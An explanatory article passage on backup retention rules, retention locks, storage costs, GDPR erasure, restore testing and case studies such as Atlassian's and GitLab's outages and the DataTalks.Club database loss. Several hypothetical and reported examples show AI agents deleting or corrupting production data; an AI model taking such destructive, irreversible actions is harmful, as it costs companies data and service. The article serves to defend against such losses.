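The flooding that the NCSC warns about, in which new backups push out the clean ones, can also happen by accident. Suppose a company makes one backup a night and keeps the latest 14. At 09:00 an agent empties a table by mistake and tries to repair it, making a new backup every ten minutes as a precaution. By 11:20 it has made 14, and the last clean copy has expired. If the company instead kept every backup for 14 days, the extra backups would not shorten the life of the last clean copy.

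Deleting copies at a set age can leave a company with no backups if new ones stop being made. If the nightly job breaks on 1 March and nobody notices, a 14-day rule will have deleted every copy by the middle of the month. A rule that keeps the latest 14 copies, whatever their age, would preserve all of them.

The free backup program restic offers both kinds of rule and keeps a copy if any of the owner's rules matches it. According to restic's *Removing backup snapshots*, its time rules count back from the newest backup, not from today's date, so copies don't expire just because new ones have stopped arriving. This is safer than giving each copy a fixed expiry date, but the owner has to run the clean-up.

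Rules that keep one copy per day or week can let an intruder who is able to add backups, but not delete them, cause genuine backups to be deleted. Suppose the owner tells restic to keep three weekly copies, which means the newest from each of the last three weeks. The intruder creates three empty backups and gives each a false date, slightly later than the genuine backup from that week. The next clean-up keeps the empty copies and deletes the genuine ones.

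For this reason, restic recommends a rule that keeps every copy from within a chosen period. But if that period is seven days, an intruder who goes unnoticed for eight can delete all the good copies. A post on restic's forum, *Security suggestion for append-only servers*, proposes that the server reject any backup dated more than, say, an hour in the past. That seems a better remedy for false dates, because the clean-up would no longer depend on dates the intruder can choose.

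### Cleaning up an append-only store

The store in that example is append-only, so the intruder can add new backups but can't delete old ones. Such a store eventually fills up, so someone with fuller rights has to prune it by deleting backups the owner no longer wants.

Pruning can make an intruder's deletions permanent. In the append-only mode of BorgBackup, another free program, a delete command appears to succeed but only marks the data as deleted. The owner can use a log of every change to return the store to its state before the intrusion. But BorgBackup's *Additional Notes* warns that a scheduled clean-up from an administrator's machine makes the mode pointless, because it permanently removes whatever the intruder marked. Since version 1.2, a separate "compact" command frees the space, so owners can leave that command out of scheduled jobs.

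BorgBackup advises owners to verify the stored data before compacting, and perhaps to look through the backups by hand. The automatic check detects damaged storage, but it would pass an intact copy of an empty database.

Thomas Waldmann, who works on Borg, wrote in a mailing list reply that owners can either keep every backup and pay for ever more space, or make sure before deleting any that the remaining backups are all they need. Waldmann (2018), in *questions about append-only mode repository*, admitted that Borg offers little help with such checks. A cloud retention lock avoids the risky clean-up because each copy's expiry date is set from the start, but the copy then expires on schedule whether or not anyone has checked later copies.

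### Daily, monthly and yearly copies

Most owners don't need to keep every daily copy for years. A tiered schedule keeps many recent copies and fewer old ones. The NCSC's example is daily backups for a month and monthly backups for a year, or about 41 copies instead of 365. An example from restic starts with 100 years of daily backups and keeps seven daily, five weekly, 12 monthly and 75 yearly copies. After removing duplicates, fewer than 100 of the 36,500 backups remain.

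Wide gaps between old copies increase the amount of work lost in a full restore. If an agent starts corrupting data on 20 March and someone notices in August, the newest clean copy may be from the end of February. A full restore would lose nearly three weeks of work from before the damage, as well as everything since. The gap is usually acceptable for slow corruption, because the company will be repairing individual records anyway.

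Records created after the last clean monthly copy are harder to recover. If a customer signed up on 5 March and the agent corrupted the record on 25 March, only the daily copies made between those dates held the correct version, and those expired in April.

The simplest way to use retention locks is to set each backup's retention period when it is created. The copy from the last day of each month might get a one-year lock and all the others a 30-day lock.

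### What 35 or 90 days of backups cost

Cloud backup services generally store one full copy and after that only the parts that have changed. The space needed is roughly:

storage = full copy + (daily change × retention days)

A 10-terabyte database that changes by 2% a day produces 0.2 terabytes of changes daily. Keeping 35 days of backups takes 10 + (0.2 × 35) = 17 terabytes, and keeping 90 days takes 10 + (0.2 × 90) = 28 terabytes. Keeping backups more than two and a half times as long therefore takes only 65% more space.

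In its pricing examples, AWS charges $0.05 per gigabyte per month to store backups in Virginia. It also charges to restore file storage and to copy backups to another region. Moving data out of AWS altogether costs more, at $0.09 per gigabyte, according to an older price list in How-To Geek's *AWS S3 pricing explained*.

| Charge | Price per GB | 35 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage, each month | $0.05 | $850 | $1,400 |
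| First full copy to another region, once | $0.02 | $200 | $200 |
| Daily changes to another region, each month | $0.02 | $120 | $120 |
| Restoring all 10 TB of file storage | $0.02 | $200 | $200 |
| Moving all 10 TB out of AWS | $0.09 | $900 | $900 |

Storing a copy in another region also roughly doubles the storage charge. The transfer price in the table is for virtual disks, and some file systems cost twice as much to copy. Restoring an ordinary disk backup is free, according to *AWS Backup pricing* by Eon, which sells backup software.

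Each extra day of retention adds 200 gigabytes, which costs $10 a month. That is cheap for a company that would struggle to survive losing its database. Using a second provider costs more than the storage alone, because AWS charges $540 a month to send out 200 gigabytes of changes every day, on top of the second provider's own charges.

A tiered schedule may save less space than the number of copies implies. For this database, 30 daily copies take 16 terabytes. If the same 2% of the data changes every day, 11 older monthly copies add only about 2 terabytes. If different data changes each day, each monthly copy adds up to 6 terabytes and the total can reach 82 terabytes, only 1 terabyte less than keeping daily copies for the whole year. An owner should measure how much data changes between monthly copies before counting on a saving.

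Old copies cost less in archive storage. How-To Geek lists Deep Archive, the coldest class of S3, at $0.00099 per gigabyte per month. Twelve full monthly exports of the database would take up 120 terabytes and cost about $119 a month. Adding 35 days of ordinary backups brings the total to $969 a month, so the company could keep copies going back a year for less than the price of 90 daily copies. It would have to make and lock the exports itself, and retrieving one at the standard speed would cost $200.

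Cheap storage also has minimum charges. AWS's *Amazon S3* lists minimums of 180 days for Deep Archive and 90 days for two faster archive classes, so a file deleted after a week is still billed for the full period. For backups of S3, AWS bills any file under 128 kilobytes as if it were that size. A hundred million thumbnails of 10 kilobytes each total one terabyte, but backing them up costs as much as backing up 12.8 terabytes, or $640 a month instead of $50.

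These prices may rise. Hard drives and solid-state drives have both doubled in price because of demand from AI data centres, according to *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026). *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent* (Kovar, 2026) reports that the storage company NetApp raised its prices for hard-drive systems by up to 40% in the autumn. A company that locks its backups for years commits to an amount of storage without knowing what it will cost.

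### Paying for a mistake until the lock ends

If nobody can remove a lock, the company must pay to store even a mistaken backup until the lock expires. Suppose an engineer, or an agent writing a backup plan, accidentally includes 100 terabytes of temporary files and locks the backup for a year in compliance mode. At $0.05 per gigabyte per month, the company pays $5,000 a month, or $60,000 over the year, even if someone discovers the mistake the next morning. With a 30-day lock, the same mistake would cost $5,000.

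The company can limit this risk by setting a maximum retention period on the vault, as AWS allows, so that the service rejects any backup with a longer lock. It can also lock each backup for a short time and extend the lock after someone has checked the contents. Mistakes then cost less, but an intruder who blocks the extensions can wait for the short locks to run out. I would use short locks with extensions for the occasional very large backup and fixed locks for the nightly ones.

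### One isolated copy instead of two

Sending backups directly to AWS's logically air-gapped vault saves the cost of a second copy. In the example above, keeping 35 days of backups only in the isolated vault costs $850 a month, compared with about $1,700 for keeping them in an ordinary vault as well, assuming the same price for each.

The saving is smaller for virtual disks and some databases, because AWS charges for their temporary snapshots until the copy finishes. AWS's *Streamline ransomware protection while reducing cost with logically air-gapped vault primary backup* recommends backing up no more than once a day for the greatest saving. With hourly backups, the charges for temporary snapshots may offset much of the saving.

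They also create a gap in protection. If the copy to the isolated vault fails, AWS keeps the temporary snapshot in the ordinary vault for the full retention period. If the isolated vault doesn't support a type of data, the backup stays in the ordinary vault and AWS still marks the job as successful, with a message explaining why the backup stayed there. A company that checks only for failed backup jobs could believe for months that its backups were isolated. It needs to check soon after each job where the backup ended up, because AWS removes the records of copy jobs after 30 days.

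AWS argues that customers who use the isolated vault don't need a separate backup account, because the data already sits in an account that AWS owns. This is mostly right when the threat is a hostile administrator, against whom an ordinary, unlocked copy in the same account would add little protection.

The company now has only one backup, in the same region as the original and under the same provider's software. This doesn't meet the 3-2-1 rule, and no other copy remains if the vault has a fault or the company loses access to it. For a second region, AWS recommends either replicating the live data or copying backups to a locked vault there, but only the backups would help after a deletion. The $850 saved each month would nearly pay for moving one full export to another provider. A company that can afford only one backup should put it in the isolated vault, but one that already pays for two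 would do better to move the second copy than to drop it.

### Locked copies and the right to erasure

Long retention also conflicts with privacy law. Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, people can in many cases require an organisation to erase their personal data "without undue delay". The organisation cannot erase data from copies under a compliance lock until the lock expires.

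Data protection authorities disagree about what the organisation must do. Poland's authority, UODO, takes the strictest view. Its *Usuwanie danych z kopii zapasowych systemów informatycznych* (2025) states that a justified deletion request also covers backups, and that the law does not allow an organisation to refuse because it cannot delete single records. It quotes a government suggestion that the organisation restore each backup, delete the record and back up the data again. Nobody can replace a locked copy this way, and even without locks, repeating the process for 41 copies of a 10-terabyte database would be a great deal of work for one request.

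The European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities work together, is more flexible. Its *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) draws on answers from 764 organisations. The board accepts that changing backups may not always be advisable, but then expects organisations to record erasure requests and apply them to restored systems. Half of the responding authorities had concerns about how organisations handle backups. The board acknowledges that it may need to explain what "without undue delay" means for backups, so organisations can't yet know how long they may lock one.

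Britain's regulator, the ICO, allows data to remain in backups until newer ones overwrite it, provided the organisation puts it "beyond use" and is open about this, according to its *Right to erasure*. France's authority takes a similar view and expects the organisation to tell people when the backups will expire, according to *Data deletion from backups* (2025) by the Polish consultancy ODO 24. The consultancy calls the conflict between immutable backups and the Polish position unsolvable. That is nearly true for organisations under the Polish authority, but elsewhere three remedies can reduce the conflict.

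A short lock is the easiest way to reconcile locked backups with requests to erase personal data. If every backup expires within 30 days, erased data disappears from the last copy at about the time the organisation has to answer the request. Monthly copies kept for a year make erasure hardest, but they are also the ones that help against slow corruption. An organisation could leave unneeded personal details out of these copies.

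An organisation can also erase the data again after every restore. According to ODO 24, Denmark's authority recommends a register of erasure requests that identifies the records to delete without repeating the personal data in them. The register has to be stored outside the database, because otherwise restoring last month's database also restores last month's register, and every request since then is lost. The register also needs its own backup and has to be kept as long as the oldest copy of the data.

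The most thorough remedy is to encrypt each person's data with a separate key. When someone asks for erasure, the organisation destroys that person's key, which makes the data unreadable in every backup at once without changing the locked copies. The EDPB lists replacing personal data in backups with random characters as a good practice. Destroying a key has much the same effect, but an authority might not accept it.

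Deleting these keys becomes the easiest way to destroy the data. Without a backup of the keys, an agent that empties the key store makes every customer's records unreadable, including those in locked copies. But if that backup is locked for a year, nobody can fully erase a person's data for a year. A reasonable compromise is to lock the key backups for 30 days and the data for longer. Erasure then takes up to 30 days, and the organisation has the same 30 days to notice a key deleted by mistake.

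## Recovery: how long a restore takes and how it is tested

Even with a clean copy in the store, a company can wait days before its service runs again. Copying 50 terabytes at one gigabyte per second takes 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours, and copying is one of six stages in a restore.

The table gives invented times for a company with a 50-terabyte database. In one case, an agent deletes the database by mistake and the company restores it in the same account. In the other, an intruder has had administrator rights, so the company restores the database into a new account.

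| Stage | What people have to do | After a mistake | After an intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Notice that data is missing | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
| Decision | Choose which recovery point to restore, and where | 30 minutes | 12 hours |
| Access | Get a login and permission to read the backups | 30 minutes | 4 hours |
| Rebuilding | Set up networks, permissions and keys | 30 minutes | 24 hours |
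| Copying | Move 50 terabytes | 14 hours | 14 hours |
| Checking | Confirm that the data is complete and the application works | 2 hours | 12 hours |
| Total | | 18 hours | 68 hours |

Doubling the copying speed would save seven hours in either case, which is more than a third of the shorter outage but only a tenth of the longer one. Some stages can overlap. For example, engineers can set up permissions while the data is copying.

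The recovery time objective (RTO) has to cover all six stages, because customers lose the service as soon as the deletion happens. A company that times only its restore jobs will underestimate how long its outages last.

In two real cases, a single stage took up nearly the whole outage. GitLab, a software development platform, lost its main database in January 2017 and had to restore it from cheap disks. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the disks were limited to about 60 megabits per second, less than 1% of the speed in the example, and copying took around 18 hours.

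Recovery at DataTalks.Club was slow because AWS took about 24 hours to make its hidden snapshot available. Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* reports that a database of the same size now restores every night in 20 to 30 minutes. Faster disks would therefore have made almost no difference to the length of the outage.

### Restoring into a clean environment

After an intrusion, the old account may still contain altered programs, logins the intruder created, or a scheduled job that deletes data. Anything restored there could be attacked again. It is safer to restore into a clean environment, a new account or set of servers that shares no credentials with the damaged one and has no connection to it.

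After an agent's mistake, stopping the agent and revoking its credential is usually enough. Engineers should still restore the data alongside the damaged database, not over it, so that they can recover any records newer than the backup.

Isolation adds steps to a restore because the barriers that block intruders from the backups also block the company's own staff and programs. Someone has to find the separate login or wait for an approval vote. The new account used for the restore has none of production's networks, roles or keys, so engineers have to create them. They also have to give the application new passwords for its database, payment service and email, because the intruder may have copied the old ones. They scan the restored data and programs before connecting anything, then send users to the new address.

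AWS's *Restore testing* lists common reasons why trial restores fail. Most are problems with the setup of the account, which can stop a restore even when the backup itself is fine. The account may have no network for the restored server, or the role that performs the restore may lack a permission or not be allowed to use the encryption key.

A company can do much of this work beforehand by keeping an empty recovery account ready and storing a written description of its networks and permissions, such as Terraform files, outside production. Grigorev used Terraform to rebuild other parts of the DataTalks.Club platform fairly quickly while AWS staff looked for the snapshot.

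The sign-in system must be restored early, because nobody can log in to the other systems without it. Yet companies test its recovery much less than that of their documents and email. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) reports figures from the backup company Keepit showing that for every four companies that run a yearly recovery test on such everyday applications, only one has tested its sign-in system. Quest Software (2026) surveyed 650 IT and security leaders and found that fewer than a quarter tested recovery of their sign-in systems every six months, and 24% never did.

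### Atlassian: intact backups and a two-week outage

Atlassian makes Jira and Confluence, which companies use to track work and share documents. In April 2022 it deleted 775 customers' sites by mistake. Its backups survived, but some customers waited up to 14 days to get their sites back.

In its review of the incident, Atlassian (2022) explains that one team asked another to remove an old app from customers' sites. The request should have listed the app's identifiers, but it listed the identifiers of entire sites. Atlassian's deletion API accepted both types and gave no warning. On 5 April, a script deleted 883 sites in 23 minutes.

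The usual precautions did not catch the error. Reviewers had checked the script's commands but not the identifiers. The test environment did not contain those identifiers, so a trial there could not have revealed the mistake. An earlier run on 30 live sites had worked because its list of identifiers was correct. Monitoring raised no alarm because the script deleted the sites through a standard procedure. A customer reported the problem eight minutes after the script started, and engineers traced it to the script just over an hour later.

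Atlassian kept immutable backups for 30 days and regularly tested them. It could restore any single data store to an earlier time, or restore all customers into a new environment. But it could not automatically restore several hundred customers into systems that other customers were still using.

Each data store held many customers' records. Rolling a whole store back to 5 April would have erased unaffected customers' newer work, so engineers had to extract the deleted customers' records from the backups and restore them piece by piece.

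Atlassian's first method created a new site for each deleted one. Each new site had new identifiers, so engineers had to replace the old ones in records across Atlassian's products and in other companies' apps. The method took about 70 steps, mostly one after another, and about 48 hours for each batch of sites. At that rate, the work would have taken three weeks.

On 9 April the engineers proposed re-creating the deleted records under their old identifiers. This removed more than half of the steps and let teams do many of the others at the same time. Restoring a site then took about 12 hours. Atlassian used this method for 771 of the 883 sites between 14 and 17 April, although the 112 sites it restored with the earlier, slower method had slightly more than half of the affected users.

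Communication also broke down, because the script had deleted site addresses and administrators' contact details. Atlassian's support form required a valid site address, so most affected customers could not use it. Staff spent days rebuilding the contact list from billing systems and old support tickets. Later, more than 450 support engineers worked in shifts to check the restored sites by hand.

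Atlassian met its recovery point objective (RPO) of one hour but missed its recovery time objective (RTO). It reports losing no more than five minutes of data per customer. For 57 customers, however, engineers selected backups by hand and restored some databases to an earlier point than intended. Atlassian later recovered the missing data, but was still helping those customers restore it when it published its review of the incident.

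Better isolation of the backups would not have shortened this outage. A delay before deletion could have prevented it, and Atlassian later announced one for whole sites. Rehearsing a restore of hundreds of sites spread across shared stores would also have helped, as Atlassian had practised restoring only single sites and whole data stores.

### GitLab: an empty bucket and a lucky snapshot

In 2017, a GitLab engineer who was trying to repair a database replica meant to empty the replica's data folder but ran the command on the main database. The engineer stopped it within a second or two, but it had already deleted about 300 gigabytes.

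The team then went through its other copies:

- A nightly job was supposed to export the database to S3, but the bucket was empty. The export program was built for an older version of Postgres than the database used, so it stopped with an error every time.
- The job sent an email whenever it failed. The receiving mail server rejected these emails because they lacked the required authentication, so nobody saw them.
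- Azure could take snapshots of the disks, but GitLab had not turned this on for the database servers because it assumed that its other methods were enough.
- The replica held no data, because engineers had already emptied it during the repair.
- A daily snapshot for the test environment did work, but the latest one was almost 24 hours old.

GitLab restored from an extra snapshot that an engineer happened to have made by hand about six hours before the deletion, to try out a change in the test environment. GitLab estimates that it lost about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Customers' code survived because GitLab stored it separately.

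The copy GitLab restored from had been made for testing and lacked webhooks, the settings that notify other programs of events. GitLab removes these when it loads production data into its test environment, so engineers had to recover them from a second copy. They also moved the database's numbering forward by 100,000 so that new records could not receive numbers already used during the lost hours. A team that first discovers such details during an outage will lose time dealing with them.

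GitLab found that the backups went untested because nobody was responsible for testing them. The bucket was probably empty because GitLab also removed old exports automatically, and continued to do so after new exports had stopped. An alarm for any day without a new file would have revealed the fault long before the deletion.

### Six levels of testing

Backup tests range from reading a status message to a drill in which people try to destroy the copies.

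| Test | What a pass shows | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Job reported successful | The backup program finished without reporting an error | An empty source database, or a copy in the wrong vault |
| Checksum | The stored file has not changed since the program wrote it | Data that was already wrong, or a lost encryption key |
| Trial restore | The backup can become a running disk or database | Missing or altered records |
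| Application query | The records that the query covers are there and readable | Damage to other records, and faults outside the database |
| Full rebuild with production credentials withdrawn | Staff can restore the whole service without help from production | Weaknesses that would let an administrator delete the backups beforehand |
| Authorised deletion drill | The backups survive an administrator who tries to destroy them | Attacks with other credentials, and mistakes by the provider |

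A backup can pass a checksum test even if its decryption key is lost, because software can calculate the checksum without decrypting the file. A company could verify its backups this way for a year and then discover that nobody can read them.

During the full rebuild test, the company blocks its staff's production logins and has them restore the service from written instructions. This reveals easily overlooked dependencies, such as a password manager that people open with their production login. Restoring 50 terabytes of file storage would cost about $1,000 at AWS's price of $0.02 per gigabyte. The staff time probably costs more, so a company might do this once or twice a year and run the cheaper tests every night.

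Restore tests don't check who can delete the backups, so a company could pass them for years even if any administrator could erase its copies. In the deletion drill, testers therefore get written permission and the same rights as a production administrator, and try to destroy the backups of a test environment.

The company builds the test environment from the same template as production and fills it with made-up data. Its retention locks should use the shortest period the service allows, because nobody can remove a compliance lock after the drill. The testers try to delete backup copies, shorten the retention period, stop the backup job and disable the encryption key. Colleagues record which attempts work and which raise an alarm.

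Someone other than the testers should check the list of targets before the drill starts, because the testers also have rights on the live systems and a wrong list caused the loss at DataTalks.Club. After the drill, the company has to compare the test environment's settings with production's. The test backups might have a locked policy while the real ones have an unlocked one, the kind that Storm-0501 probably removed on Azure.

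### DataTalks.Club's nightly test

Since the deletion, Grigorev has run an automatic restore test every night. AWS makes its usual backup at 2 am. At about 3 am, a small program creates a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. A second program then counts the rows in one table to confirm that the database can answer queries. Afterwards it stops the database, so Grigorev pays for storage but not for computing, and deletes the copy from the night before.

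This is a good test for a platform that one person runs. It would have revealed GitLab's failed exports within a day, and it leaves a recent copy that Grigorev can start if production goes down.

However, a row count misses many problems. Counting the rows of an empty table returns zero without an error, so the program also needs to compare the count with an expected number, and Grigorev does not describe such a comparison. The count also covers only one table, so the others could be empty or missing.

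Even a row count of the right table can't detect wrong values. If an agent replaced every course answer with the word "test", the count would stay the same. Similarly, if an alarm for sudden drops went off only when a table shrank by more than 1%, an agent could delete 19,000 of the platform's 1.9 million answers in a night without triggering it.

The answers and scores in finished courses should no longer change, so an easy way to improve the test would be to have a program calculate a checksum over those records every night and report any difference. This would detect slow corruption of old data. For courses in progress, whose records still change, the program could look up a few test students whose answers Grigorev already knows.

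The nightly test also uses AWS's automated backup, the type that disappeared with the database in February. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev describes a separate nightly export to S3 that doesn't depend on the database or on Terraform. A script can rebuild a working database from those files on a local computer, where Grigorev uses it for experiments. Each experiment therefore informally tests this export.

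### What AWS can test automatically

AWS Backup has offered a similar service since before the DataTalks.Club incident. The customer sets a schedule and chooses which vaults and types of data to include. In each test, AWS restores one recovery point for each database, disk or bucket, measures how long the restore takes and later deletes the restored copy. A related AWS tool can compare the restore time with a target.

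The customer can test either the latest recovery point or a random one from a chosen period of up to a year. Random selection is better at finding faults in older backups. If one in ten of a company's stored backups is unusable, 12 monthly tests of random backups have about a 72% chance (1 − 0.9^12) of including at least one bad one. Testing only the latest backup might never find one.

AWS leaves a resource out of the test if none of its recovery points fall within the chosen period. If the period is seven days and a database's backups stopped eight days ago, AWS does not test that database. The report could then show only successes even though the backups have stopped. A company should compare the list of tested resources with the list of those it wants to protect.

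A successful restore job also doesn't prove that the data is usable. According to AWS's *Restore testing validation*, checking the restored data is optional, and the customer has to build the check. AWS will keep the restored copy for up to seven days while the check runs.

AWS recommends running restore tests in a separate account. This is wise because each test creates a full copy of the company's data, which needs the same protection as the original. AWS uses a label to find the copies it should delete, so if someone removes the label, the copy stays until a person deletes it.

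### How often restores succeed

Nearly all recent figures on testing and recovery come from companies that sell backup or security products. These companies measure different things, so their results are hard to combine.

In Veeam's *Data Trust and Resilience Report 2026*, a survey of more than 900 security leaders, 90% were very or extremely confident that they could recover within their RTO. Among those hit by ransomware in the past year, only 28% said they had recovered all the affected data, and 44% had recovered less than three-quarters of it. The full report describes the 28% as a share of incidents that caused operational loss or encrypted data, which is a narrower group, so the exact base is unclear. The survey also found that 57% of respondents tracked restore testing as a measure of readiness, which does not mean that their tests succeeded.

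The software company OpenText found an even wider gap in a survey of nearly 1,800 IT and security leaders. According to BetaNews' *Confidence in ransomware recovery is high but actual success rates remain low*, 95% were confident about recovery, but only 15% of those attacked had fully recovered their data. This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems, because most of the confident respondents had not been attacked, and some of them may well have had good backups.

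A third survey, Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), reports much better results. A research firm interviewed 2,158 people whose organisations had suffered a ransomware attack. Where attackers had encrypted data, 66% of the victims used backups to recover, up from 54% the year before, and only 2% got nothing back. But getting some data back is a much weaker result than recovering all of it. And 48% of these victims also paid a ransom and got data back, so their recoveries did not depend on backups alone.

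Sophos also reports that 55% of all victims recovered within a week and 83% within a month. These figures include the 41% of attacks that defenders stopped before encryption, so victims who had to restore their data probably took longer.

Dell's *Resilience Debt* gives the most direct comparison of testing and results. Organisations that tested recovery at least monthly had a 55% success rate, compared with 35% for those that tested infrequently. Dell does not define success there or say how many organisations were in each group. Organisations that test often may also have more staff and newer equipment, so testing may not explain the whole difference. Dell also reports that 57% of organisations recovered less effectively than planned in their latest incident or drill. This figure isn't entirely bad news because it includes drills, which are meant to find faults.

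Keepit (2026) based its annual report on a year of backup and restore activity in its own systems, so, unlike a survey, it doesn't depend on what customers say they do. Most restores were downloads of single files, according to Campus Technology, and these are poor preparation for a full recovery. Channel Insider's *Keepit* adds that major outages in the news did not lead customers to test more. Keepit's customers all pay for a backup service, so companies in general may test even less.

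None of these figures gives the chance that a cloud restore will work. Estimating it would require a count of attempted restores, all judged by the same definition of success.

### Do recoverable backups reduce ransom payments?

Better evidence exists on whether victims pay. In a study of ransomware attacks on companies between 2019 and 2022, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, in *Ransomware Economics*, combined Dutch police reports with the records of a company that helps victims recover. They sorted the victims by the state of their backups:

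| Backups after the attack | Victims who paid | Victims who did not | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 76 | 27% |
| Present, but not recoverable | 45 | 33 | 58% |
| Partly recoverable | 24 | 63 | 28% |
| Fully recoverable | 13 | 109 | 11% |

Victims whose backups had failed paid the ransom twice as often as those who never had any. Meurs and colleagues suggest that companies with valuable data are more likely both to make backups and to pay. For a company that already makes backups, the most useful comparison is therefore probably between victims whose backups failed, 58% of whom paid, and victims who could restore everything from their backups, 11% of whom paid.

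They then used a statistical model on 382 attacks to separate the effect of backups from that of other factors, such as insurance, revenue, data theft and whether the victim had hired the recovery company. The odds of paying were 27 times lower for victims with recoverable backups. The University of Twente described these victims as "27 times less likely" to pay, which is wrong because the figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities.

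The odds of paying are the number of victims who pay divided by the number who don't. For victims without backups, the odds were 28/76, or 0.37, which is a 27% chance of paying. Dividing these odds by 27 gives 0.014, so the model implies a drop to about 1.3%, roughly a twentieth of the original chance. In the raw data, the share who paid fell only from 27% to 11%. The adjusted and raw results differ so much that the figure of 27 depends heavily on the model, and the table is a safer guide.

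The study has other limits. Most victims were Dutch, and one person classified all the cases to protect confidentiality. Police records were often incomplete. Victims in the recovery company's records paid much more often than those known only to the police, so a different mix of sources would change the percentages. The association the study found also doesn't prove cause, because attackers who managed to destroy the backups may also have been better at getting victims to pay.

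The study also did not separate isolated backups from ordinary ones, so it supports the claim that victims with usable backups pay less often, but not that any particular type of vault reduces payments. The 13 victims who paid despite having full backups paid an average of about €1.5 million, more than any other group. Some of them may have paid because data had been stolen or because of the time a restore would take.

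### What the rules require

Two official frameworks cover much of this topic but emphasise different parts of it. Article 12 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, deals with backup and recovery. The Essential Eight is the Australian government's set of basic security measures.

| | DORA, Article 12 | Essential Eight |
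|---|---|---|
| Segregation | A firm that restores backups on its own systems must use systems physically and logically separate from the source | Secure and resilient storage, but no specific demand for a separate account or provider |
| Deletion rights | No specific rule | At the strictest level, not even backup administrators have them during the retention period |
| Testing | Periodic tests of backup and recovery procedures | Test restores to a common point in time, as part of disaster recovery exercises |

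DORA's segregation rule applies to the systems on which a firm restores its data, so it supports restoring into a clean environment. Because the rule refers to the firm's "own systems", it is not entirely clear whether it covers restores inside a provider's cloud. Article 12 also requires firms to check the data after an incident, including by reconciling records, which is much more thorough than counting rows.

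The Essential Eight is much clearer about deletion. It also requires organisations to restore data, applications and settings to a common point in time. This addresses a problem Atlassian had with 57 customers, whose databases were not all restored to the same point.

Neither framework specifically requires a deletion drill. AWS suggests using its automated restore test results as evidence of compliance, but a firm could submit a year of successful restore job records even if no one had looked at the restored data or tried to delete a backup.
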